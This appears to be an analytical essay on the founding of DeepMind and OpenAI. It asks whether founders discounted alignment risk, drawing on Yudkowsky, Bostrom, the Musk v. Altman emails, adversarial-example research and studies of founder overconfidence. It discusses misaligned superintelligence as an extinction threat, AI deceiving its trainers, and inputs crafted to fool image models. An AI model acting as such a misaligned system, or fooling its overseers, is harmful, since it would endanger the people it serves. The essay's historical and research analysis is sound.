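None of this shows that an investor discounted the danger. Someone who thinks that AGI is coming and could kill everyone has a reason to fund teams that share that worry. The money could still speed up a race. Keach Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, counts Thiel's conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress among the origins of OpenAI. If so, Yudkowsky's introduction helped to produce both DeepMind and OpenAI, which set out to catch up with it.

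In a 2023 Twitter post, which Torres quotes with light editing, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

Altman was at least partly teasing, as Torres acknowledges. Yudkowsky had been complaining in public about the race, and Altman, one of its leaders, was thanking him for it. People exaggerate when they tease, so "critical" may be too strong. The remark about DeepMind's funding agrees with other accounts. The one about OpenAI is harder to interpret, because Altman doesn't say what Yudkowsky convinced him of. It might have been that superintelligence was possible, or that it was too dangerous to leave to Google. Altman doesn't mention alignment, so he isn't admitting that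 he ignored it.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI and told them that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger (*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They say they also advised Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. They published this account about ten years after the event, cite no letter or notes from the time, and have an interest in having been right.

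If their memory is accurate, though, OpenAI's founders had also been warned in person about the specific thing they were planning, which counts heavily against explaining OpenAI's founding by the wording of a general warning. The founders may have thought the specific warning mistaken or been more concerned about Google, but they can hardly have missed it.

The two-sided warning may not have been what first attracted Legg to AGI. He reportedly came across the idea in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, when, as Byrnes points out, Yudkowsky didn't yet believe in the danger. If so, Legg heard about the benefits of AGI some years before Yudkowsky began to say that they depended on alignment. Legg did come to take the danger seriously, and in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, he wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

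Byrnes separates the institute's plan to build an AI from Yudkowsky's efforts to get people to take superintelligence seriously. He doubts that the plan did much to speed up the race. He would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat the institute, and guesses that Hassabis expected it to fail. But he thinks there is a strong case that Yudkowsky's efforts brought superintelligence closer, though they also helped to create the field of alignment research. The New York Times profile offers a small piece of evidence for this. Its author writes that he still meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, somewhat sheepishly, that they chose their careers after reading *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long work of fan fiction intended to teach clear thinking.

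The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen apparently holds a broader view, reported second-hand by Alexander Berger, the co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, in a 2021 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Berger said Nielsen thinks that one of the biggest effects of worry about AI among effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar or hour, was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger added that he wasn't saying Nielsen was right, or that the result was clearly bad. The dates fit OpenAI better than DeepMind, because effective altruism was only about a year old when DeepMind was founded in 2010. For DeepMind, the claim holds only if it includes Yudkowsky's older circle. Berger was describing a rise in awareness, and said nothing about founders misjudging their chances.

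### Who says that founders ignored the condition?

Yudkowsky has come closest. In 2021 he wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", which is a judgment about the launch's effects. Big Think reports that he described his own reaction in an October 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, saying launch day was when he realized humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". He said more about the founders in 2023, on the podcast Bankless.

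In the *Full Transcript* of that interview, Yudkowsky recalls a conference Musk attended on the risk of an AI disaster. Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people would finally notice the problem. Instead, the conference led to OpenAI, which he calls "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". As he tells it, the founders feared that secret elites would get hold of AI, so they proposed to open it up to everyone. Musk had once compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky says the founders' solution was to put a summoning circle in every household. Yudkowsky thought it didn't matter who owned AI, because nobody knew how to build a safe one.

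On this account, the founders worried about who would own the machine and took its alignment for granted, more than they overestimated the chance of alignment. Altman's and Musk's emails about Google and DeepMind fit this description quite well. But Yudkowsky doesn't think the prize distracted them. He says Musk's friends had been calling him a Luddite for expressing any concern about AI, and that Musk chose an approach that sounded like openness and progress so that they would stop.

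This is Yudkowsky's guess about Musk's motives, offered eight years later, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. By his own account, he had also opposed the project from the start. His dismay seems old and consistent, since he told much the same story about 2015 to Bankless and to Klein. His account is better evidence of how he felt than of what Musk was thinking.

Yudkowsky makes a more general charge in the same interview. He says that people writing a new operating system who have heard of computer security, but doubt that it is really so hard, have effectively zero chance of producing a secure system, and that AI developers are in about the same position with alignment. He also compares AI to a nuclear weapon that anyone can make from laundry detergent. It spits out gold as it grows, until at some size that nobody can calculate it ignites the atmosphere, and several of the chief executives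 in charge mock the idea that it could.

If Yudkowsky is right about how hard alignment is, those executives overestimate their chances. But that may be because they read the evidence differently, and he doesn't say that the promised benefits lead them to discount the danger. He comes closest when he mentions chief executives "whose job depends on them not caring", but there he blames their incentives, which would be the same if nobody had ever written a warning that also described the benefits.

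Torres makes the strongest causal claim, arguing that no group has done more to speed up the race than the people who warn about it, and that without them there would probably be no race at all. This follows partly from Torres counting Altman, Musk, Legg and Amodei, who helped found the companies, among those who voice "doomer" concerns, because each has said that AGI could be catastrophic. Torres also writes that many of these people believed somebody would eventually build AGI and prided themselves on being cleverer and more rational than others, so they thought they were the best group to build it safely.

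Torres's version does describe people who overrate their own chances. But Torres attributes their mistake to a high opinion of their own intelligence, which a reader can have without being tempted by immortality or riches. Torres also quotes no founder who reasoned this way, and infers it from the general reputation of Yudkowsky's followers.

The bluntest statement of the claim is in a machine-written summary, on a podcast site, of The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), an episode about Yudkowsky's influence. According to the summary, tech leaders heard that AI was powerful and decided to build it anyway, while the message not to build it yet was "lost in translation". In the episode, Yudkowsky says that he had tried to keep things from going terribly and "did not get the thing I wanted". He would presumably agree with the summary, but the summary isn't anyone's testimony.

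None of these people explicitly reports that a founder thought alignment more likely because the prize was so attractive. Not everyone in the same community agrees that OpenAI did harm. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), the researcher Andrew Critch judges that OpenAI has reduced the risk on balance, because it released helpful but visibly fallible products that gave the public something concrete to argue about.

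### Bostrom's UnHerd interview

In one well-documented case, readers accepted only the half of a warning that they liked. Bostrom gave an interview in 2023 to UnHerd, a British online magazine, and Mowshowitz's *Bostrom Goes Unheard* compares what he said with how people interpreted it.

Roughly the first 80% of the conversation was about danger. Bostrom said that he still expected a fast takeoff by most people's standards, that users will remove any safeguards from an openly released model, and that AI could strengthen surveillance and make a tyranny permanent. Then he tried to explain why alignment is hard. About 26 minutes in, the interviewer, Flo Read, raised the worry that powerful people might get superintelligence first and take control. Mowshowitz had the impression that Bostrom wasn't getting across that the central threat was something else. Read had just spent several minutes listening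 to an expert on alignment, but she went straight to the question of who would own the machine, as Yudkowsky says OpenAI's founders did.

In the last fifth of the interview, Bostrom turned to the opposite danger, that humanity might never develop advanced AI. He said this would be tragic, because all the paths to really great futures eventually lead through it. He had recently begun to worry that rising alarm might overshoot and end in a "permafrost", in which nobody ever builds it. He called this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier. He compared public concern to a wrecking ball that nobody can control precisely.

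Bostrom also gave a reason to want AI fairly soon. Humanity may have to get through dangerous advances in synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI. People have to survive all three if AI comes last, but if it comes first and goes well, it can probably deal with the other two. With an illustrative 10% risk of extinction from each, the chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and with AI first it is 90%. He added that the real choice is more complicated, because people also need time to prepare for AI. The advantage in this example disappears if hurrying raises the risk from AI to about 27%.

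Read asked whether he regretted his focus on risk. "Yeah," he said. He explained that for decades there had been perhaps 10,000 people building AI and five or so thinking about how to control it. Now that others recognized the problem, he said, he had less need to add to the concern. He added that the best level of concern would still be slightly higher than the current one.

Jordan Chase-Young, an AI enthusiast, posted a long transcript of this part and wrote that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk" and now feared that a herd mentality would crush AI. Another enthusiast, Louis Anslow, said that Bostrom had broken ranks. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to Chase-Young's post under the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist", because Thiel had repeatedly called Bostrom the Antichrist. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was less pleased and wrote only "FFS". UnHerd made the opposite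 mistake, promising in its headline to explain how AI will lead to tyranny.

Mowshowitz found Chase-Young's introduction highly misleading, though not quite a lie, since Bostrom had said that he had regrets. The enthusiasts celebrated a change of sides even though the transcript below the introduction included Bostrom's statements that an overshoot was unlikely and that people should worry more than they did.

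They also mistook a common opinion for a change of mind. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replied by quoting his own 2022 statement that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would be "the worst catastrophe in history". MIRI's leaders have been among the people most pessimistic about alignment, yet they too were telling the public that humanity must have this technology one day. Mowshowitz agreed that never building it would be tragic, but far less tragic than everyone dying. He put the chance that AGI is never built at under 10%, provided that it is not too difficult technically and civilization survives the next few decades.

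The episode is only suggestive evidence about founders. It took place years after DeepMind and OpenAI began. The people who seized on Bostrom's remarks already wanted AI to develop quickly, and they were claiming a famous ally rather than working out the odds of alignment. There is no sign that any of them revised an estimate or started a company as a result.

Even a reader who wasn't hopeful could misread Bostrom. Bensinger, who disagreed with him, took him to be worried about "a strong chance we'll overreact", though Bostrom had called an overreaction unlikely. Mowshowitz thinks Bensinger picked up the exaggeration from the way the enthusiasts had framed the discussion.

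## What OpenAI's founders wrote when they decided to build

A few months before he proposed an AI lab to Musk, Altman published two blog posts about superintelligence, which he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he described its development as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear, but less likely to kill everyone. Like Bostrom, he thought a superintelligence could wipe people out without malice, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He wrote that it might not be possible for humanity to survive the development of superintelligence.

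In the second post, reprinted with the first on the forum page *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman called on governments to monitor companies' progress and require safeguards, such as computers cut off from any network and human approval for each round of self-improvement. He also wanted the first superintelligence to have built-in rules against harming humanity. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of this. He wrote that superintelligence could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but that "in my opinion it is not the default case". He understood both the promise and the danger and, like Bostrom, expected a bad outcome unless people worked to prevent it.

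Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and "especially" Dario Amodei. So at least two people who would shape OpenAI, Altman and Amodei, knew of the two-sided warning by early 2015, months before the lab existed.

The second post also contains a reason to build. Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first superintelligence would matter so much. Anyone who believes that and considers himself one of the good guys can start a lab without being at all optimistic about alignment.

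### From the first email to the launch

In his email of 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought he could recruit many of the field's top fifty or so researchers. The comparison fits, because many physicists joined the original Manhattan Project out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

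A month later Altman sent a fuller plan, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released in Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI. The lab would try to build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman thought safest because it spread power widely. He added that "safety should be a first-class requirement", which to engineers means something a design must provide from the start. He did not write what the lab would do if it couldn't meet that requirement.

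Altman also had a letter calling for regulation, which he suggested holding back until the lab was under way. He could then release it and explain that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In February Altman had called for rules on everyone who developed superintelligence, but by June he had put starting a lab ahead of asking for those rules. The delay did no obvious harm, because a lab of seven to ten people posed no danger in 2015.

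Safety plans became more specific that autumn. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that in October Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk answered that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. On 20 November, Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' contracts would mention the rule.

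The founders made these plans before the company had a name, which suggests that they had not forgotten the danger. But the plans are mostly about release. A second key helps if the lab has a dangerous system under control and somebody wants to release it. It helps much less if the system is misaligned and capable enough to cause harm during testing. Altman had considered that case in his blog post, where he wanted safeguards during development, though he doubted that they would prevent anything beyond accidental errors.

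As the launch approached, the founders wrote more about their rivals. Musk suggested the name "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, 11 December, Altman asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year because he had heard that DeepMind was about to make them huge counteroffers. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that their competitors outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin", but that they had right on their side. "I like the odds," he wrote, meaning the odds of OpenAI prevailing over those competitors. Nobody in the released emails from 2015 estimates how likely the finished machine was to be safe.

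### An early critic and Sutskever's reply

Six days after the launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) pointed out an omission in Altman's reply to the journalist Steven Levy, who had asked him and Musk whether their technology might empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman had said that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor, which was much safer than having a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. If that one AI went wrong, he added, nothing could counteract it.

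So Altman did consider a machine that went wrong. But a crowd of AIs can restrain a rogue only if most of them do what people want, and Altman assumed they would. The blogger objected that Altman and Musk talked about who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave or something", and thought that if anyone could control the first one, even Dr. Evil, that would be better than humanity had any right to expect. The blogger also argued that openness would help careless developers most. A careful team might work out how to build a superintelligence and then hold off for years to test it, but if the team had published its methods, someone less patient would run them.

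The blogger knew that the founders had read Bostrom. He thought they might know something he didn't, or might have made a simple mistake. His conversations with people in the field worried him more, because they gave him the impression that competition was heating up. To him, OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by careful people who feared that careless ones would overtake them. He was sympathetic to the warnings, and within a week of OpenAI's launch he was already attributing its founding to rivalry.

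On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent the essay to Musk and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded it, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and if "a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one", then publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He also wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

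Sutskever's reply is some of the best evidence against the idea that the founders ignored the condition. He accepted that the critic's premise might be true and changed his view of what the lab should eventually publish. But he applied the point only to other people. He didn't mention that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, OpenAI might also build an unsafe one by accident.

Musk sometimes acknowledged that OpenAI might cause the disaster it was founded to prevent. In April 2016 he emailed Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to ask him to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. He mentioned the risk in passing, describing OpenAI's goal as developing safe AGI "(and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions)".

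Two months earlier, Greg Brockman, the co-founder who handled OpenAI's hiring, had asked Musk how much to offer new researchers. Musk told him to go higher, and said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought there was probably a more than 10% chance that DeepMind would create what he called a "deep mind" within two or three years.

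### What "building safe AGI" required in 2017

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a long message titled "The business of building AGI". He argued that progress depended on hardware, and that within about four years a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Finding the right algorithm might take another two to four years. He then listed what OpenAI needed in order "to be in the business of building safe AGI":

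- the best AI results in the field every year
- 5,000 graphics processors, up from 600, as soon as possible
- a staff of 200 by January 2020, up from 55
- an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new chip

The heading includes the word "safe", but no item on the list is safety work. That is an odd list of requirements if Sutskever thought alignment was a hard problem that had to be solved within six to eight years.

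Sutskever's list looks less odd as a request for money. Three of the four items needed large amounts of capital, which he wanted to discuss with Musk, and safety research was cheap by comparison. OpenAI was also already doing safety research. In June 2016, some of its researchers and others at Google published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited list of ways AI systems can go wrong by accident. In June 2017, a month before Sutskever's message, OpenAI researchers published a method for training AI systems on human judgments of their behavior, together with researchers from DeepMind, the rival OpenAI's founders feared. That method was a forerunner of the one Aschenbrenner later described. Sutskever's message is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI was doing, though it is good evidence of what he thought the company lacked.

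The message does contain one forecast about a problem close to alignment. Near the end, Sutskever reported progress on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. A typical one is a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice, which make the model confidently name the wrong object. "We will completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August," he wrote, which was seven weeks away.

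In his next update, eight days later, he reported a new way to fool a model, with an example that worked on a camera from every angle. In December 2018, Altman still hoped for a system that would "never make an image classification mistake a human wouldn't".

### Adversarial examples nine years later

The problem is still unsolved. The main defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the results. Bunzel (2026) collected results in *VanillaBench* for 30 models trained this way on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. On average, the models classified 73% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 47% under attack. The training also made them about 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs than models of the same design without it.

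The best models do better than that average, but far worse than people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four strong models. The best of them classified 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 62.3% when an attacker could shift each color value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The researchers then generated 1,008 images on which pairs of the models disagreed sharply, and asked 60 people which of two labels fit. A person's answer matched the majority view of the other participants about 86% of the time. On images designed to make a given model disagree with another, that model's predictions matched people's answers about half the time, as often as chance would predict. Even the models that best withstand small alterations therefore place the boundaries between categories differently from people.

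Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer an explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They took all the images that a network confidently puts in a category, such as "cat", and measured how many independent ways those images can vary. For small pictures made of 3,072 numbers, real photographs of cats vary in about 10 ways by one measure, while the images that a standard network confidently calls cats vary in about 3,060. These images fill so much of the space of possible pictures that a small change to almost any picture, including one of a dog, can make the network call it a cat. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller categories, but even the best networks' categories were far larger than human ones.

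Salvatore and his coauthors call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment. They warn that making an AI behave as people intend on every text and image it might encounter may be harder than making it recognize cats reliably. Researchers have failed for more than a decade to solve the easier problem, which Sutskever expected to finish in a summer.

A missed deadline for one problem in computer vision doesn't show what chance Sutskever gave alignment as a whole. He was also too hopeful about robots. In the July update he expected a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube that September, but in December 2018 Altman still listed the Rubik's cube among demonstrations to come. Sutskever's forecasts about the computer game Dota were much more accurate. He seems to have been optimistic about engineering in general, rather than about safety in particular. Such optimism could still lead someone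 to overestimate the chance of alignment, but the promise of superintelligence need not have caused it.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

In the summer of 2017, the founders decided they needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. Shivon Zilis, a Musk adviser who carried messages between the two sides, reported that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

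Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) gives Altman's later account of the talks. The other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and he said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman told the jury he hadn't felt comfortable with that.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

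The founders mainly feared that a person or company would control AGI and use it badly. They worried first about Google, then about DeepMind and Hassabis, and by this time about one another. These fears make sense only if a person or company can control AGI.

Two passages in the email are evidence about whether the prize distorted the founders' judgment, and they support different answers. In the first, Sutskever and Brockman admitted they had been careless about what Musk's control would mean for the world. They wrote that planning for success had seemed so presumptuous that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success". If the prospect of godlike technology had drawn them into the project, one would expect them to have thought a great deal about those implications.

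In the second, they admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They hadn't challenged Musk over control because their own shares seemed good enough, "so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

In this passage two founders say that a reward, equity, kept them from facing a danger, Elon Musk. Discounting the condition "if aligned" would work the same way. The passage shows that these two people could overlook a serious risk when doing so was profitable, but also that they could catch themselves within weeks and say so, at some cost. Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

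### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

The emails' fullest statement of the two-sided warning came from Brockman. On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that night with a plan to expand. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was the moral high ground, and that to keep it they had to put increasing effort into "the safety/control problem". He explained, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also proposed that OpenAI adopt the outlook of the Cold War slogan "better red than dead" and prefer losing to destroying the world in a race to the finish.

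Brockman understood that nobody wins with a misaligned AI. Yet in the same email he wrote that OpenAI was on what he believed was the only path to solving safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. That deadline would have been January 2021. In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and allowed another four years for the work.

Of the emails, this one comes closest to the response that the claim describes. Brockman knew that failure would kill everyone, but he treated alignment as a scheduled task that he expected to finish on the way to AGI. Whether he was discounting the condition depends on why he thought three years would be enough. He may have misjudged a young field in good faith. He was also writing to a donor whose money he needed and who had just told him that OpenAI was failing, so he may have understated the difficulty. He doesn't connect his confidence to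 the benefits of AGI anywhere in the email.

The draft charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 committed OpenAI to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Founders who expected to solve alignment without special effort would have had little reason to offer this. But the offer covered only projects that OpenAI trusted, and for three years the founders had been writing to one another about how little they trusted the leading project, Hassabis's DeepMind. In February, Zilis had told Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down.

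### What the exhibits can't show

Almost all of these messages became public because of a lawsuit about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Lawyers on both sides had reason to look for emails about ownership and control. A discussion of how to keep an AI from deceiving its trainers would have helped neither side, so the founders may have thought less about control and more about alignment than the exhibits suggest. OpenAI was defending itself when it chose which messages to publish on its blog, including Sutskever's July 2017 list and Brockman's 2018 plan.

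Parts of the texts are also missing. In the July 2017 message, several blacked-out lines follow the promise about adversarial examples. Altman's June 2015 plan listed five people he wanted to govern the technology. Three of their names are hidden in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, but the compilation gives them as Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

The founders also did much of their talking outside email. They mention phone calls and meetings throughout their messages, and in December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not put some matters in email. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* concluded from the lack of reasoned debate that people at the top simply improvise. Another disagreed, writing that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, that each had met Bostrom at least once in 2015, and that the founders had clearly held long,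 reflective discussions.

The lawyers' choices can't fully explain the emphasis on control, because the founders also emphasized it in the Levy interview, which they gave freely to promote their lab. But Altman's blog posts, written when he had no lab to promote, are mainly about a machine that nobody controls. Either his main worry changed during 2015, or he described different worries to different audiences.

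### Musk's testimony

In court in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Larry Page. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk called that insane, he said, and Page called him "specieist".

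Musk's account cites a quarrel with a powerful rival as a reason for starting the lab, but no book or essay. Altman's half-teasing thanks to Yudkowsky in 2023 may be the closest any of the founders has come to crediting a particular writer who warned of the danger. But Musk's quarrel was about extinction. If he remembers it correctly, he started the lab partly because the man in charge of Google's AI didn't mind if machines replaced everyone, so his fear was about misalignment as well as power. At the time, he more often wrote that DeepMind wanted one mind to rule the world.

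There are two reasons to be cautious about Musk's testimony. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the Page story "oft-told", and stories tend to get neater with retelling. Musk was also suing OpenAI for abandoning its ideals, so it helped his case to say he had founded it for noble reasons. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had the opposite interest. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), he told the jury that Musk's ultimate concern was winning the AI race with Google.

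OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, so the court never had to decide between the two accounts. But both accounts attribute Musk's part in OpenAI to his opposition to Google, which was also the reason Altman gave in his first email.

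## Whether founders are too optimistic about conditions like this one

Sutskever expected to solve adversarial examples in seven weeks, and Brockman expected OpenAI to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. Researchers see similar optimism in new business owners, who usually think their chances are excellent and much better than those of comparable firms. It is less clear whether this optimism extends to a condition like "if aligned", or whether the prize contributes to it.

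Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, nearly half of them in retail. Each owner rated the odds that their business would succeed, from 0 to 10 out of 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours". The average answers were 8.1 and 5.9. A third of the owners gave themselves 10 out of 10. Overall, 68% thought their own chances were better than those of similar businesses, and 5% thought they were worse. Earlier research suggested that at least half of new businesses close or change hands within five years.

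Suppose AI founders overestimated the chance of alignment by the same 22 points. With the break-even threshold of 0.91 used earlier, a founder whose evidence supported a chance between 0.69 and 0.91 would build by mistake, but one whose evidence supported 0.5 would still stay out. Optimism of this size therefore couldn't by itself explain why someone with evidence for only an even chance would build. That person would also have to value the prize unusually highly or fear a rival.

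Cooper and colleagues checked whether confident owners had better reasons for their confidence. Education, experience, starting capital and other advantages together explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves. Badly prepared owners were as hopeful as well-prepared ones. If AI founders are similar, outsiders can learn very little about a safety plan from how confident its author sounds.

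The survey has two weaknesses. It did not define "success", so an owner who hoped to sell at a profit after three years could count that as success, while the earlier research would have counted it as a business changing hands. The owners were also already committed, and the typical one had been in business for a year and worked at least 60 hours a week. People tend to talk up an option after they have chosen it, so the owners' confidence may have been a result of starting the business and not a reason for it. Anything an AI founder says after starting a company may be biased in the same way.

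The answer also depends on which founders one studies. Dinlersoz and Ma (2026), in *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation*, compared 17 million US business applications with what happened next. Applicants overestimated how many people they would employ, mainly because many who expected to open and hire never did. Those who expected to open and did so usually hired more people than they had predicted. Someone who studied only the businesses that opened would conclude that founders are too cautious. DeepMind and OpenAI are famous because they lasted, so their founders' confidence in their companies now looks justified, but that isn't evidence about alignment. People who read the same warnings and decided not to build anything don't appear in the record.

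Technology startups are a closer match than shops. In a survey of more than 700 startup founders by the investment firm First Round Capital, reported by Fortune (2016), nearly 20% were certain their companies would reach a value of $1 billion. But *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014), a review of the research, cites a study of venture-backed startups in which the founders' shares ended up worthless almost three-quarters of the time. The founders in First Round's survey thought the most likely cause of failure was being unable to raise more money, ahead of any fault in the product. Sutskever's 2017 list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI had a similar emphasis, as it included hardware and staff but no safety work.

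### Contests of skill

Altman's first argument for OpenAI was that someone other than Google should build AGI first. Experiments on market entry test claims like this, in which people compare themselves with rivals.

In the best-known experiment, which Åstebro and colleagues describe, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had students at two American universities choose whether to enter a "market" in which their pay depended on their rank among the entrants. Chance decided the ranks in one version, and scores on a trivia quiz decided them in the other. Significantly more students entered when the ranks depended on the quiz. They correctly predicted that too many people would enter, but each expected to be among the best and entered anyway.

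Camerer and Lovallo called part of this mistake "reference group neglect". *Overconfidence*, an online chapter on behavioral economics, explains that participants who had signed up because they thought they were skilled seemed to forget that the others had signed up for the same reason. Founders who start a lab because they consider themselves unusually careful could likewise forget that other founders may have started theirs for the same reason. OpenAI's founders wanted to protect the world from DeepMind, but four years before OpenAI existed, DeepMind's co-founder Legg had called AGI his number one risk for the century.

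Whether people rank themselves too high or too low against others can depend on how hard the task is. Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished three meanings of "overconfidence". Overestimation is expecting to do better than you will, overplacement is ranking yourself too high against others, and overprecision is being too sure that your estimate is accurate. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but rank themselves too low.

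For example, suppose people expect to get five answers out of ten on a quiz, but it is so hard that the average score is two. Someone who has just taken it might guess that they scored three. They know less about how everyone else did, so their guess for the others stays closer to five, at four. If their real score was two, they have overestimated it and still think they did worse than most people. A related experiment on market entry, also described in the chapter, found that too many people entered only when an industry looked easy, and too few entered when it looked hard.

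If alignment felt very hard to founders, then, they should have doubted that they would be better at it than Google. OpenAI's founders apparently had no such doubts. Perhaps alignment didn't feel hard to them, or perhaps they were comparing motives instead of skill. The second explanation fits the emails better, since Musk complained about DeepMind's "philosophy" and not its competence. But Moore and Healy's result is less reassuring about the absolute chance of success, because people overestimate that chance on hard tasks, and a builder has to compare it with the break-even threshold.

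Some people may also enter contests without overrating themselves. Grieco and Hogarth proposed that people like to gamble on uncertain outcomes in areas where they feel competent, and they report an experiment that confirmed this, in which overconfidence played no role. Another study in the review by Åstebro and colleagues compared 700 Chinese entrepreneurs with 200 other people. The entrepreneurs were more willing to enter a contest of skill, but they didn't overrate their relative performance more than the others did. They may have liked competing. A machine-learning researcher who enjoys hard technical bets might start an AI lab for the same reason, with an honest estimate of the risk.

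A meta-analysis gives another reason not to treat founders' overconfidence as a single trait. Because earlier results conflicted, Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022) combined 62 studies in *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*. They found that overestimation, overplacement and overprecision had different effects from one another across the stages of starting and running a business.

### Inventors who heard that they should stop

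Most business owners never get an expert's verdict on their idea, but some Canadian inventors paid for one from a center that began at the University of Waterloo. The center advised many of them to give up. In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) found that 29% of the inventors who got this advice kept spending money on their invention, and 51% kept spending time on it. Follow-up data showed that the advice was good, because the extra effort produced little or nothing of value.

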